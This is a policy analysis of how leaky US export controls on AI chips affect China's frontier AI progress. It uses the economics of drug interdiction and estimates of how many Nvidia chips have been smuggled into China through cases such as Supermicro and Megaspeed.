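# How leaky controls on AI chips affect a rival's frontier AI progress

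## What a partial chip control is and what has to be judged

AI chips are processors that perform the matrix multiplications modern AI models rely on, very fast and in parallel. The US company Nvidia designs most of them. Since October 2022 the United States has required exporters to get a licence before shipping the most powerful AI chips to China, and for most of that time it has granted few. In *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, the Washington think tank CSIS lists the policy's first aim as cutting China off from the hardware that future AI will need.

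A partial chip control reduces a rival's supply of AI chips without cutting it off. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that Chinese firms lawfully buy large volumes of the chips that remain legal, reach restricted ones through the cloud, and smuggle others. Chinese factories also make some, and Chinese companies still have chips they bought before the rules changed. Supporters mostly accept that the controls are partial. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the goal as a barrier to entry so high that cobbled-together strategies collapse, and explicitly not as a perfect embargo. So even a large count of smuggled chips cannot by itself show that the policy has failed.

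### The dispute

One camp holds that even leaky controls keep Chinese AI behind. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by Rhodium Group, places the AI developer Anthropic and many China hawks in this camp. They think the United States has a limited window in which its lead in computing power matters most, because AI is starting to speed up the development of better AI, and that any delay in tightening the rules wastes that window. The Cipher Brief, a security news site, quotes a defender of the controls who says that despite the smuggling they "impose a large differential cost on China's AI development".

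That quotation also contains the other camp's argument, that a determined state can pay the extra cost. If Beijing regards frontier AI as a matter of national security, a control that raises the price of each chip works like a tax, and the training runs go ahead on a bigger budget. Critics add that controls may also backfire. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress on 1 December 2026 that a full ban would push China to build up its own chip industry, as ABC News reported in *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Huang has an obvious financial interest in saying so. In *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), Chatham House, which does not sell chips, still expects controls alone to "largely fail", partly because of smuggling but more because developers keep finding ways to get better models out of the same hardware.

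The main question is whether money can overcome the controls. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that "money has never been the problem for us" and blamed the chip bans instead. Taken at face value, his remark counts against the view that the controls act as a tax, because a tax would make money the problem. But *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, 2025), which repeats the remark, concludes that the controls had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models. Settling the question requires data on how much computing capacity China gets and how China uses it.

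### What the chips do

Compute is the computing capacity used to train and run AI models, and a developer spends it in three ways.

To train a model, a developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through it, measures the error in its predictions and adjusts its billions or trillions of internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce that error, repeating the process for weeks or months. No single chip could hold a frontier model or finish the job in a reasonable time, so engineers split the work across thousands of chips. The chips have to combine their results at every step before the next can start, so slow links between them leave expensive processors idle. Training therefore needs large, tightly connected groups of chips, called clusters, and 30,000 smuggled chips scattered among 200 buyers would not work as a cluster of 30,000. CSIS estimates that training GPT-4 took about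 25,000 chips and the leading US runs of around 2025 about 100,000, and it expects runs to use millions by 2030 if the trend holds.

Before and between the big training runs, researchers experiment by training many smaller models to find out which ideas work, and most don't. *Beyond Chips*, from the American Action Forum, includes this work when it defines compute as the resources needed to "train, deploy, and improve" AI. Small clusters are often good enough for experiments, so a patchy supply of chips harms them less than it harms the big runs.

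Inference is running a finished model to answer users. Each request needs only a few chips, and a company can spread the work over many sites. Training now also involves inference, because developers improve models partly by having them generate huge numbers of trial answers and rewarding the good ones. A chip that is poor at classic training may therefore still help to train a model.

### The controls since 2022

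- **October 2022.** The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, put advanced AI chips on its control list. It also required licences for goods bound for Chinese supercomputers and chip production, as Converge Digest summarised the rule. The limits covered both a chip's arithmetic speed and the speed of its links to other chips, so Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for China, with slower links. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that BIS relied too much on link speed and underrated what a developer can do with a large number of weaker chips.
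- **October 2023.** BIS dropped link speed as a test, according to Access Partnership's *Access Alert*, and the new limits caught the A800 and H800. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has far less arithmetic power.
- **April 2025.** Washington required a licence for the H20 too, which stopped sales. In July it reversed itself and promised to grant the licences.
- **January 2026.** BIS began to consider sales of the much stronger H200 case by case. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, calculate that the change could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. Deliveries started only in August, as James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, and by mid-November Nvidia had stopped them, according to Reuters' *Nvidia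 stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).
- **November 2026.** A rule in force since 19 November requires a licence for chips that data centres anywhere will use to provide large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that it also formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that BIS had declined to enforce.

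The policy has loosened as well as tightened, and its effects are delayed because a company has to obtain chips, install them and train on them before it can release a model. A Chinese model from late 2026 therefore reflects chips that its developer got under several of these regimes. People often make the mistake of judging the newest rule by the newest model.

US controls don't account for every chip that China lacks. Beijing has its own import licences for the H200, and Rhodium Group describes a Chinese government that tries to forgo US chips to build up domestic ones. Import figures don't distinguish a shortage that Beijing chose from one that the US control caused.

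### Four possible outcomes

The lag is the number of months between the leader reaching a capability and the rival reaching it. China would probably lag or lead by some amount even without controls. The quantity to judge is the delay, which is the part of the lag that the control causes.

| Outcome | What happens | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | The rival gets the same compute at about the same cost | Controlled chips sell in the rival's market at close to the foreign price, and developers there keep their plans |
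| Higher cost only | The rival pays more and loses no time | A price premium persists, but compute keeps pace with what developers want and release dates hold |
| Constant delay | The rival reaches each capability later, by a steady number of months | The leader has a steady multiple of the rival's compute, and developers go short of chips even when they have the money |
| Growing delay | The delay lengthens from year to year | The leader's multiple keeps rising, and each new model from the rival trails by more than the last |

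A steady multiple gives a steady delay because the leader's compute keeps growing. Suppose it doubles every year and the rival always has a quarter as much. The rival then reaches any given amount of compute two years after the leader, this year and every year. If its share drops to an eighth, the wait becomes three years. (The wait for a given capability can be shorter, since the rival can learn from the leader's published work and models.)

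In Rhodium Group's scenarios, the effect of a chip control depends heavily on how fast China's own chip production grows. Rhodium estimates that with strict enforcement, US installed compute in 2027 would be 12 times what Chinese firms can use, compared with 6 times under looser rules. By 2030 that multiple of 12 would rise to 17 if Chinese chip production grows slowly and fall to 5 if it grows fast, so the same policy could produce a growing delay or a shrinking one. Under a more transactional approach, in which Chinese firms rent compute from US cloud companies, the multiple would fall from a peak of 7 in 2027 to 5 or 3.

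Evidence from the companies themselves does not clearly show that chip controls cause delays that money can't fix. The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that the Chinese developer Z.AI had fallen behind schedule with its next flagship model. Its rival Moonshot expected the gap between major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it lost all access to overseas compute. But one of the newspaper's anonymous sources attributed Z.AI's delay partly to US AI companies' better safeguards against distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. Those safeguards are separate from chip controls. Moonshot's figure is a forecast for a complete cutoff, and a twelve-month gap would slow progress little if the resulting model improved twice as much.

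The opposite error is to conclude from a good Chinese model that the controls did nothing. AI Frontiers avoids this error on chipmaking by considering how far China's leading chip manufacturer would have got if the Netherlands had not blocked the sale of the company's first extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, the tool for making the most advanced chips. But on models, it infers from similar benchmark scores alone that the controls had little effect. Without the controls, the scores might have been closer still, or China might have been ahead.

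### Quantities that are easy to confuse

AI chips differ too much in performance for a simple count to mean much. CSIS estimated that at the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about three to one. But 1.9 million of China's were of the H20 class, and an H20 has roughly 15 percent of the arithmetic performance of Nvidia's H100. Analysts therefore convert to H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same arithmetic performance on paper. If all 1.9 million were H20s, they would come to fewer than 300,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e, about a third of China's total, which implies that China had some 2 million H100e. The unit ignores memory and the links between chips. The H20 has faster memory than the H100, so H100e understates how well it serves users.

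It also matters whether a figure covers one year's supply or all the chips a country has. AI Frontiers cites testimony by the US commerce secretary that Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, would make only 200,000 of them in 2025. But up to 2024 Huawei had used a shell company to obtain more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, so its 2025 output was a poor guide to how many it could install. In a growing market, though, older chips quickly become a smaller share of the total. If purchases double every year, half of all the chips a country has ever bought arrived in the past twelve months.

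A country's total compute can understate or overstate its ability to train frontier models. CSIS argues that China doesn't need parity with the United States, only enough compute in one place for at least one laboratory to match the best American one, and it thought China could already do this at the scale of 2025. A threefold national disadvantage might therefore leave China's strongest developer with no disadvantage. But AI Frontiers mentions media reports that up to 80 percent of China's AI chips may sit unused, many of them in badly run data centres. Unused chips count towards the national total but don't train models.

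Judging the controls also requires asking whether they limit training or deployment more. AI Frontiers argued in 2025 that they had limited deployment more, and pointed to DeepSeek, which had to restrict access to its service after a popular release, presumably because it lacked inference chips. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, claims the opposite, that affordable deployment is manageable but frontier training is difficult. Both may have been right at the time. A developer with too few chips can choose which activity to cut, and domestic chips that can serve users free up Nvidia's for training. The speed of a developer's service is therefore weak evidence about its training.

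### The steps of the judgement

1. **Theory.** The economics of interdiction, which grew largely out of research on illegal drugs, predicts how a market responds when enforcement raises the cost of supply. It shows when a control cuts consumption and when it mostly raises the price.
2. **Quantity.** How much compute gets through, in H100e, and how uncertain is the count?
3. **Price.** How much more does a controlled chip cost inside China than where Nvidia sells it legally? Does the difference pay for the smugglers' risk, or does it exist because no more chips can be had?
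4. **Substitutes.** What can developers get from weaker legal chips, rented foreign data centres and Chinese production?
5. **Stockpiles.** How long do chips bought before a rule took effect put off its bite?
6. **Ability to pay.** Could the Chinese state and its large companies cover the whole extra cost, and would more money bring more chips?
7. **Conversion into months.** How long does a given shortage of compute hold up a frontier model, once more efficient algorithms have made up part of it?
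8. **Full estimate.** What delay do the earlier steps imply together, and does it fit the gap between the best Chinese and US models?

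## What the economics of interdiction predicts

Governments have intercepted illegal drugs for decades without stopping the trade, so economists have a long record of how partial controls affect a market.

### Enforcement as a tax

The basic account comes from *Risks and Prices* (Reuter and Kleiman, 1986). Drug dealers want to make money, so they pass the costs of enforcement on to their customers. One cost is the drugs they lose. In an example from *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (Caulkins and Reuter, 2010), police seize a third of all drugs year after year, so traffickers ship 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram that users consume, and the price has to cover the extra half kilogram. The other cost is risk. Dealers who may go to prison want more money, much as deep-sea divers earn more than builders who do similar work on land. Enforcement therefore raises prices almost as a tax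 would, but the government collects no revenue from it.

A kilogram of cocaine that cost under $1,500 at export sold for around $15,000 once it had landed in Miami, whereas a courier company would carry a kilogram of a legal good from Bogotá to Miami for less than $50. Caulkins and Reuter attribute the difference to prohibition rather than monopoly, since many smugglers compete. In their breakdown of the US retail price of cocaine in 1990, the wholesale price in Colombia made up 1 percent, compensation for the risk of prison 24 percent, and compensation for the risk of violence 33 percent.

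Some smugglers can make fortunes even if the trade, on average, only compensates them for its risks. If every smuggler faces a 50 percent chance of a prison term that they would accept only for $500,000, each will charge an extra $250,000. The half who avoid prison end up $250,000 ahead and look like big winners, although the average smuggler has only been compensated for the risk.

Prices may also take years to reflect a new penalty. Drug dealers almost never make an accounting loss, so bankruptcy doesn't replace those who underestimate their risk with others who would charge more. Caulkins and Reuter say the account holds best as an average over a long period.

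### The enforcement elasticity

Let *c* be the ordinary cost of a good, meaning what it would cost to make and deliver legally, and let *e* be the enforcement cost per unit. If many smugglers compete, and any of them could bring in more at the same cost per unit, the price *P* settles at

P = c + e

Now suppose that *e* rises by 1 percent. The price goes up by 1 percent of *e*, which as a percentage of the price is e/P. If enforcement cost makes up a fifth of the price, for example, the price rises by 0.2 percent. The demand elasticity, written ε_d, turns that price change into a change in quantity. It is negative, because people buy less when the price rises. Multiplying the two gives the enforcement elasticity:

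ε_e = ε_d × e/P

Demand is inelastic when ε_d lies between 0 and −1, meaning the quantity falls by a smaller percentage than the price rises. In *The Market for Illegal Goods*, Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006) report that estimates for illegal drugs cluster around −0.5, though they call none of them reliable.

If a good costs $80 legally and $20 more to smuggle, and its demand elasticity is also −0.5, the enforcement elasticity is −0.5 × 0.2 = −0.1, so a 10 percent rise in enforcement cost cuts consumption by 1 percent. Drug consumption responds more strongly to enforcement because so little of the price of drugs is ordinary cost. In its summary of the paper by Becker and colleagues, Chicago Booth assumes that enforcement accounts for $45 billion of the costs in a $60 billion US drug market. That puts e/P at 0.75 and the enforcement elasticity at about −0.38.

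The formula is exact only for small changes. The table shows the effect of doubling the enforcement cost, assuming the demand elasticity is the same at every price.

| Good | Enforcement share of price | Demand elasticity | Price | Quantity | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive good, inelastic demand | 20% | −0.5 | +20% | −9% | +10% |
| Expensive good, elastic demand | 20% | −1.5 | +20% | −24% | −9% |
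| Illegal drugs | 75% | −0.5 | +75% | −24% | +32% |

Enforcement can still work when the enforcement elasticity is low. The elasticity applies to percentage changes, and a low enforcement cost can be raised by a large percentage. In the first example, raising it from $20 to $100 would increase the price by 80 percent and cut consumption by about a quarter, even with inelastic demand.

Becker and colleagues also show what the enforcement cost consists of. In their model it is

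e = A + θ(c + A) + θF

*A* is the amount smugglers spend per unit to avoid detection. For chips, this would include spending on shell companies, false paperwork and detours through third countries. θ is the odds of seizure, meaning the number of units seized for each one that gets through, so it is 0.5 when a third of units are seized. *F* is the penalty per seized unit, expressed in money.

The middle term, the cost of replacing seized goods, is small for drugs. Jonathan Caulkins told the Inter-American Dialogue (2026) that traffickers who lose a big shipment "can usually just replace it". If police seized a third of the cocaine leaving Colombia, replacing it would add only about half a percent to the US retail price. The replacement cost is large for chips, because smugglers pay the full legal price for them. Seizing a third of all smuggled chips would add at least half of that price to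 the cost of each chip delivered.

Governments influence *e* indirectly, by hiring investigators and inspecting cargo, and Becker and colleagues add a factor to the formula for how much this extra effort raises the odds of seizure. Those odds depend on the effort per unit smuggled. Caulkins and Reuter describe how a growing market overwhelms the police. If the market grows tenfold while enforcement grows fivefold, the risk on each kilogram halves. An agency can therefore make more arrests every year while the risk to smugglers falls.

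### Inelastic demand and the bill

When supply costs rise by some percentage, total spending on the good changes by (1 + ε_d) times that percentage. At an elasticity of −0.5, a 10 percent rise in costs raises spending by 5 percent. Becker and colleagues conclude that a tougher campaign against drugs draws resources into the drug trade even as consumption falls, because competing suppliers make no profit on average and all of the extra spending goes into labour, vehicles, guards and losses.

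When the price elasticity of demand is −0.5, selling one fewer unit raises total spending by the price of one unit, *P*. Society also loses what that unit was worth to its buyer, which is also *P*. Preventing the sale is therefore worthwhile only if the drug would have done more than 2*P* of harm to other people, even before counting the cost of policing. If drug use has any positive value to society, even one far below what users would pay, the best policy when demand is inelastic is to do nothing.

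That conclusion doesn't transfer to a state that wants to deny a good to a rival, because the buyer's loss is the aim of the policy and the rival pays most of the extra cost. The denying state does pay for its own investigators, and its companies lose sales, but otherwise it should judge the control by how much of the good the rival ends up with. By that standard, inelastic demand still makes the control less effective, because the rival pays more but buys nearly as much as before. Whether the extra spending itself could hurt the rival depends on how much it can afford.

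Leaky controls may cut leading developers' chip supply by less than they cut the country's total. When a price goes up, the buyers who drop out are those who value the good least or have the least money. A start-up may give up on smuggled chips at twice the legal price while a leading developer keeps buying, so a control that only raises the price tends to leave the remaining chips with the companies it is most meant to hold back.

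Becker and colleagues also compare prohibition with a tax on legal sales. If a government can raise smugglers' costs to some level, it can instead legalise the good, tax it so that the legal price is slightly lower, and collect the money that would have paid for smuggling. For chips, this argument favours taxed exports over a ban if the ban's only effect is to raise the price. The argument fails if smugglers can't bring in more chips at any price, because legal sales would then give the rival chips it couldn't otherwise get.

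### Mark-ups along the supply chain

A control usually acts at one point in a chain of sellers, and its effect on the final buyer depends on how later sellers set their prices. Caulkins and Reuter give the example of a kilogram of heroin that costs $50,000 when it enters the United States and sells for $500,000 on the street. If better border enforcement raises the import price to $75,000 and each later seller passes on the extra $25,000 (additive pricing), the street price rises by about 5 percent. If each seller instead adds a fixed percentage (proportional pricing), the street price rises by 50 percent to $750,000. Proportional pricing makes sense where sellers' costs depend on a shipment's value, as expected losses from theft do.

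Research on border enforcement is divided between the two. Import and retail prices for cocaine moved proportionally in the 1980s and early 1990s, but they were mostly falling, and something else could have pushed both down. Caulkins and Reuter leave the question open and suggest that the truth may lie in between.

The choice between additive and proportional pricing matters less for chips, because the legal price makes up most of the final price. If a good costs $80 legally and $100 smuggled, a $10 rise at the source takes the final price to $110 with additive pricing and $112.50 with proportional pricing. Many of the pessimistic estimates for drug interdiction rest on the tiny share of the retail price that arises abroad, so analysts who apply them to chips will underestimate how much a control at the source can raise the price.

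### When smugglers cannot bring in more

The formula assumes that smugglers can always supply more at the same cost. More realistically, each additional unit costs more than the last, because smugglers use the easiest routes first. The price then has to cover the cost of the hardest route still in use, and the people using easier routes keep the difference as profit.

Becker and colleagues show that an enforcement cost reduces consumption less in such a market, because part of it comes out of suppliers' profits. At a demand elasticity of −0.5, an extra cost equal to 10 percent of the price cuts consumption by 5 percent if supply is fully flexible, but by only 3.3 percent if the supply elasticity is 1 (a 1 percent higher price increases the quantity supplied by 1 percent). They advise targeting the small, new and financially weak suppliers, who set the price, and argue that pressure on the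 big, efficient ones mostly reduces their profits. But this assumes that the big suppliers stay in business. Shutting one down removes its whole volume from the market, and consumption falls if other suppliers can't replace it.

At the extreme, smugglers can't supply more at any price. The price then depends only on how badly buyers want the units that exist, and it contains a scarcity rent, *r*:

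P = c + e + r

In the earlier example, the good costs $100 including smuggling. If buyers want 100 units at that price but only 70 can get in, a demand elasticity of −0.5 means the price has to rise to about $204 before buyers want only 70. Of that, $100 is still cost and $104 is rent.

- Doubling the enforcement cost from $20 to $40 changes neither the price nor the quantity. It only reduces the rent to $84.
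- A richer buyer doesn't get more. If subsidies made buyers want 40 percent more at every price, flexible supply would deliver 140 units at $100 each. With supply stuck at 70, the price would go to $400 and the buyers as a group would gain nothing, although one developer could still outbid another.
- The price premium alone doesn't reveal the size of the shortage. With a demand elasticity of −1.5, the same 30 percent cut would raise the price to only about $127.

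The main distinction is whether the premium on chips is enforcement cost or scarcity rent. If it is enforcement cost, a state that is willing to pay can have as many chips as it wants, but if it is scarcity rent, more money raises the price without bringing in more chips. *The effect of variation in high-level domestic drug enforcement* (Yuan and Caulkins, 1998) makes the same distinction for drugs, between enforcement that raises the cost of supply and enforcement that creates a short-run scarcity.

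A rent attracts new smugglers, so it lasts only if something keeps them from competing it away. Demand might grow faster than smuggling capacity, for example. Caulkins and Reuter point out that newcomers to high-level drug dealing mostly learn the trade from people already in it, which limits how fast capacity can grow. If demand doubled every year while smuggling capacity grew by half, the ratio of demand to capacity would rise by a third annually. Arresting a smuggler in such a market reduces supply, whereas in a mature market the remaining dealers would order more to replace the lost supply.

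### What drug markets show

The US cocaine price is the clearest evidence against tougher enforcement. Caulkins and Reuter estimate that a cocaine seller's risk of imprisonment was plausibly more than five times higher in 2005 than in 1985, yet the price had fallen by three quarters. Pollack and Reuter (2014) reviewed the empirical studies in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?* They found that prohibition itself keeps drug prices far above what they would be in a legal market, but found little evidence that more arrests, prison terms or seizures raise them further.

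The review covers only a few studies, all with serious measurement problems. In a commentary on the review, *Yet Another Dimension of the Ineffectiveness of Supply-Side Interventions*, Mejía (2014) adds that almost none of them used variation in enforcement that was independent of the market. Police crack down where a market is growing, so a simple comparison can make enforcement look useless when it isn't. He also thinks that enforcement pushes smugglers to innovate. The finding also comes from a country where enforcement was already particularly harsh, as Aziani (2026) notes in a review of Reuter's work. Where enforcement has barely begun, the first serious effort might achieve more.

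Sudden shocks give cleaner tests. In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) tracked prices, hospital records and arrests before and after a US government operation in mid-1995 against suppliers of the chemicals used to make methamphetamine. The price tripled, purity fell from 90 to 20 percent, and the share of arrestees who had used the drug dropped by 55 percent. If that share stands in for consumption, the demand elasticity was roughly −0.7. But the price returned to normal within four months, and the other measures had nearly recovered within eighteen. Caulkins and Reuter's table of annual averages shows a price rise of only 59 percent for the same year, so infrequent price data can hide most of a shock.

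The operation had a concentrated target, since just nine factories in the world made the two key ingredients, according to Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*. Later US state laws restricted sales of cold medicines that contained these ingredients. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) compares states that acted at different times and estimates that the laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36 percent, but finds no evidence that consumption changed. Other suppliers evidently replaced the small laboratories that closed. A count of closed chip-smuggling operations can mislead in the same way, because other smugglers may replace them.

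Australia's heroin shortage of 2001 suggests that seizures matter when they also break up the smuggling operation. Police seized 126 kilograms in Bangkok in January 2000, with no visible effect on the market, and about 100 kilograms in Vancouver that September, with no visible effect there either. But the Vancouver case led investigators to a front company in Fiji, which they dismantled in October while seizing another 357 kilograms. The price of heroin in Australia rose from $750 a pure gram in 2000 to $2,250 in 2001 and was still $1,500 two years later. Researchers disagree about whether the police caused this. If they did, it was most likely by breaking up a route and the group that ran it, since the heroin alone could be replaced.

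Castillo, Mejía and Restrepo's *Scarcity without Leviathan* (2018), which they summarised for the Cato Institute, studies Colombia's shift towards seizing cocaine shipments and destroying laboratories. Between 2006 and 2009 the country's net cocaine supply fell from 522 to 200 tonnes, while the US price of a pure gram rose from about $135 to $185 retail and from $40 to $68 wholesale. They compared months with many Colombian seizures to months with few, and found that Mexican homicides rose when cocaine was scarce. They attribute this to cartels fighting over higher revenue, which scarcity produces when demand is inelastic. The supply and retail price figures don't quite fit that explanation, because a 62 percent fall in supply with a 37 percent higher price would have roughly halved spending. Peru and Bolivia probably made up part of the shortfall, or the supply estimates are too rough to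 use this way.

Cocaine supply boomed when Colombian coca growing recovered in the 2010s. In *Coca's Return and the American Overdose Fallout*, Du, Hansen and colleagues (2026) compared US counties with more and less prior cocaine use, and estimate that the extra supply caused 1,000 to 1,500 additional American deaths a year. That is hard to reconcile with the view that events in producing countries barely affect the final market.

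The newest dispute is over why US fentanyl deaths began to fall sharply in mid-2023. *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (Vangelov et al., 2026) argues that supply contracted, possibly because of action by the Chinese government. It combines US and Canadian government data with posts on Reddit, where the word "drought" appeared 10 to 15 times as often in 2023 as before, EMS1 reported. Purity fell from about 25 percent to 11 percent by the end of 2024. Reuter, who worked on the study, told EMS1 that weaker demand was an unlikely cause because the price hadn't dropped. In any market, if people use less while the price holds or rises, supply has probably shrunk.

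Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026), in *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*, examined the same purity figures by region. From July 2022 to September 2023 national purity doubled, yet deaths fell by 45 percent in the Midwest and declined in the Northeast and South. Inflation and consumer sentiment, which can't cause overdoses, tracked deaths more closely than purity did. Part of the purity data may be an artefact, because the US Drug Enforcement Administration had temporarily concentrated its sampling on large, purer shipments. Dahlen, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Proportion of Fentanyl Reports in Illicit Drug Seizures and Opioid Mortality*, found that the falling share of fentanyl among seized drugs was associated with only 9 percent of the decline in deaths, but their measure ignores purity and so would miss a shock that diluted the drug.

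Supply probably did contract, but these data can't show by how much or whether China caused it. The contraction may have lasted. Filter's *Fentanyl Pill Purity Has Dropped by Nearly Half Since 2024* reports that, by the agency's figures, the share of pills containing a potentially lethal dose fell from 76 percent in 2023 to 50 percent in 2024 and 29 percent in fiscal 2025. Critics expect substitution to end the contraction. A Cato Institute post points to chemical suppliers in India and Myanmar and to newer synthetic opioids that need different ingredients.

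### From drugs to chips

One company designs most AI chips, whereas over two million people worked in Afghanistan's opium harvest in the mid-2000s. This makes chips look more like methamphetamine ingredients than like heroin, and a control at the source could in principle limit the quantity. But smugglers buy, through intermediaries, from the millions of chips that Nvidia sells legally around the world, so production doesn't cap what they can get. The limit is more likely to be the number of willing intermediaries who can place large orders without raising suspicion.

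AI chips are easier to trace than drugs because they have serial numbers, servers are bulky, and the manufacturer knows its first customer. Those who handle them are often companies with assets and a legal business to lose. Becker and colleagues point out that fines fail against criminals who can't pay them, which leaves prison, a costly alternative. A server maker can pay, so large penalties are cheaper to impose on the chip trade than on drug dealers.

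Most of the mark-up on drugs arises at the bottom of the chain, where each dealer spreads the compensation for risk over a small quantity. In an example from Caulkins and Reuter, a smuggler who wants $5 million a year for moving 500 kilograms adds $10 a gram, while a street dealer who wants only $50,000 but sells half a kilogram adds $100 a gram. Chips go to large buyers, so their supply chain has no equivalent of the street dealer. A smuggler who wanted the same $5 million for moving 5,000 chips would add $1,000 to the price of each, a few percent of what a leading chip costs legally. Compensation for risk may therefore be a small part of a smuggled chip's price, which would make the enforcement elasticity low. But a large training cluster needs bulk deliveries, and losing one big channel could delay it.

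Chinese police don't enforce US export law, so nearly all of the enforcement cost on chips has to arise before they reach China, at the exporter or in transit. A buyer who has received the chips faces little further risk from Washington. American police, by contrast, arrest cocaine dealers in American cities, and drug prices reflect this local enforcement. Cocaine and heroin prices in the same country move together more closely than cocaine prices on different continents do. Beijing can also reimburse its companies for the premium on smuggled chips, which no government does for drug users. China's own import restrictions make chips harder to get, but Beijing can lift them at any time.

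**Quick obsolescence.** A drug is used only once, so a supply shock is mostly undone if the market recovers within eighteen months. A chip works for years, which softens the effect of a short interruption in supply, but it also falls behind newer models. A developer that gets its chips eighteen months late will be training on them when its competitors have moved on to the next generation. Interruptions that drug researchers would dismiss as temporary can therefore matter for frontier AI, if they happen often enough and affect large deliveries.

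## Counting the chips that get through

Smuggled chips are among the hardest parts of China's compute to count. US export filings show how many chips a foreign buyer has received over the years, but not how many it still has. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) note in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that US rules don't require most buyers to keep inventory logs. Analysts therefore have to start from the smuggling that investigators and journalists have found, then guess how much they missed.

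In the most detailed estimate so far, Epoch AI found that a median of 660,000 H100e had been smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered the country. Every smuggled chip has to leave legal trade and then reach a user in China, so the researchers estimated the flow separately at each end and combined the results.

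### Where chips left legal trade

The evidence on diversion is a list of cases from 2024 and 2025, drawn from indictments and press investigations, that excludes attempts known to have failed. The cases total about 157,000 chips, the equivalent of 282,000 H100s, and two of them account for roughly 90 percent of the total.

The larger case concerns the US server maker Supermicro. In 2026 prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the company, one of them an executive, with sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. Epoch AI estimates that the servers held about 80,000 chips. It assumes that half were B200s, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which have about 2.5 times the arithmetic performance of an H100. That brings the total to 141,000 H100e. Prosecutors give a specific figure only for the $510 million of servers they say reached China in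 April and May 2025, but they allege that most of the rest went there too.

The second case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s (H100e). They may have gone to China, or they may be in a warehouse or at a site that Nvidia didn't catalogue, so the range for this case starts at zero.

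The other cases are far smaller. One involved 1,776 H100s that, according to a plea deal, probably reached China. Another involved 400 older A100s, which amount to 126 H100e. Inspections don't always show how many chips a buyer still has. Avellar and Grunewald write that the Supermicro defendants allegedly staged dummy servers for inspectors.

To get from known cases to a total, Epoch AI makes three corrections:

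total = alleged chips × share that reached China × accuracy of the reports ÷ detection rate

The median estimate is 80 percent for the accuracy of the reports and about 25 percent for the detection rate, the share of all diverted compute that has become public. If three quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and all the others arrived, the total would be 191,000 H100e. Correcting for accuracy lowers this to 153,000, and dividing by the detection rate raises it to about 610,000. The actual model gives a median of 530,000 for this side.

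The detection rate affects the estimate more than anything else in the formula. With the same 153,000 H100e, a rate of 10 percent implies a total of 1.5 million and a rate of 80 percent implies 190,000. Epoch AI considers detection rates between these two plausible, and the resulting totals nearly reproduce its 90 percent interval for diversion, 180,000 to 1.6 million. Better evidence on any single case would therefore narrow the interval very little.

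Nobody has measured the detection rate for chips. The 25 percent comes from comparisons with tax evasion, where about 25 percent is detected, and corporate fraud, where 33 percent is. Detection should be easier for chips than for drugs, because a company that investigators catch once leaves records of its earlier shipments. But BIS has few resources. The Center for a New American Security's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in three reported cases, while BIS spends about $55 million a year on enforcing all export controls. Some cases also stay secret for a long time. For example, BIS had put shipments to the Supermicro front company on hold long before the indictment.

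Investigators can detect smuggling too late to seize the chips. If prosecutors charge a smuggler two years after the chips were shipped, the smuggler has already delivered them. The seizure rate used to calculate the enforcement cost could therefore be close to zero even if investigators eventually detect a quarter of the smuggling.

### Where chips appeared on the Chinese market

Chinese law doesn't prohibit reselling chips that are under US export controls, so vendors advertise them fairly openly. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell them. The estimate multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells in a year, then adds an allowance for chips that users import without a vendor.

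For 2024, Epoch AI uses ranges of 38 to 150 vendors and 204 to 12,000 chips per vendor. The geometric means are about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips, which gives 120,000 chips. If 82 percent of smuggled chips go through vendors, the total is about 146,000. The volume per vendor is the weak point, because the top of its range is almost sixty times the bottom. Some vendors may have no stock, and several may advertise the same chips.

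The researchers allowed for much larger vendors from April to July 2025, when Washington had blocked the H20. The Financial Times had reported that more than $1 billion of controlled chips entered China in those months, and that one vendor sold about $400 million.

### Combining the two sides

Since each input is a range, the researchers ran a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value from each input's range, calculates the total, and repeats this thousands of times. The median and the interval describe the resulting totals. Multiplying several uncertain numbers produces a few very high totals, so the upper end of the interval is much further from the median than the lower end.

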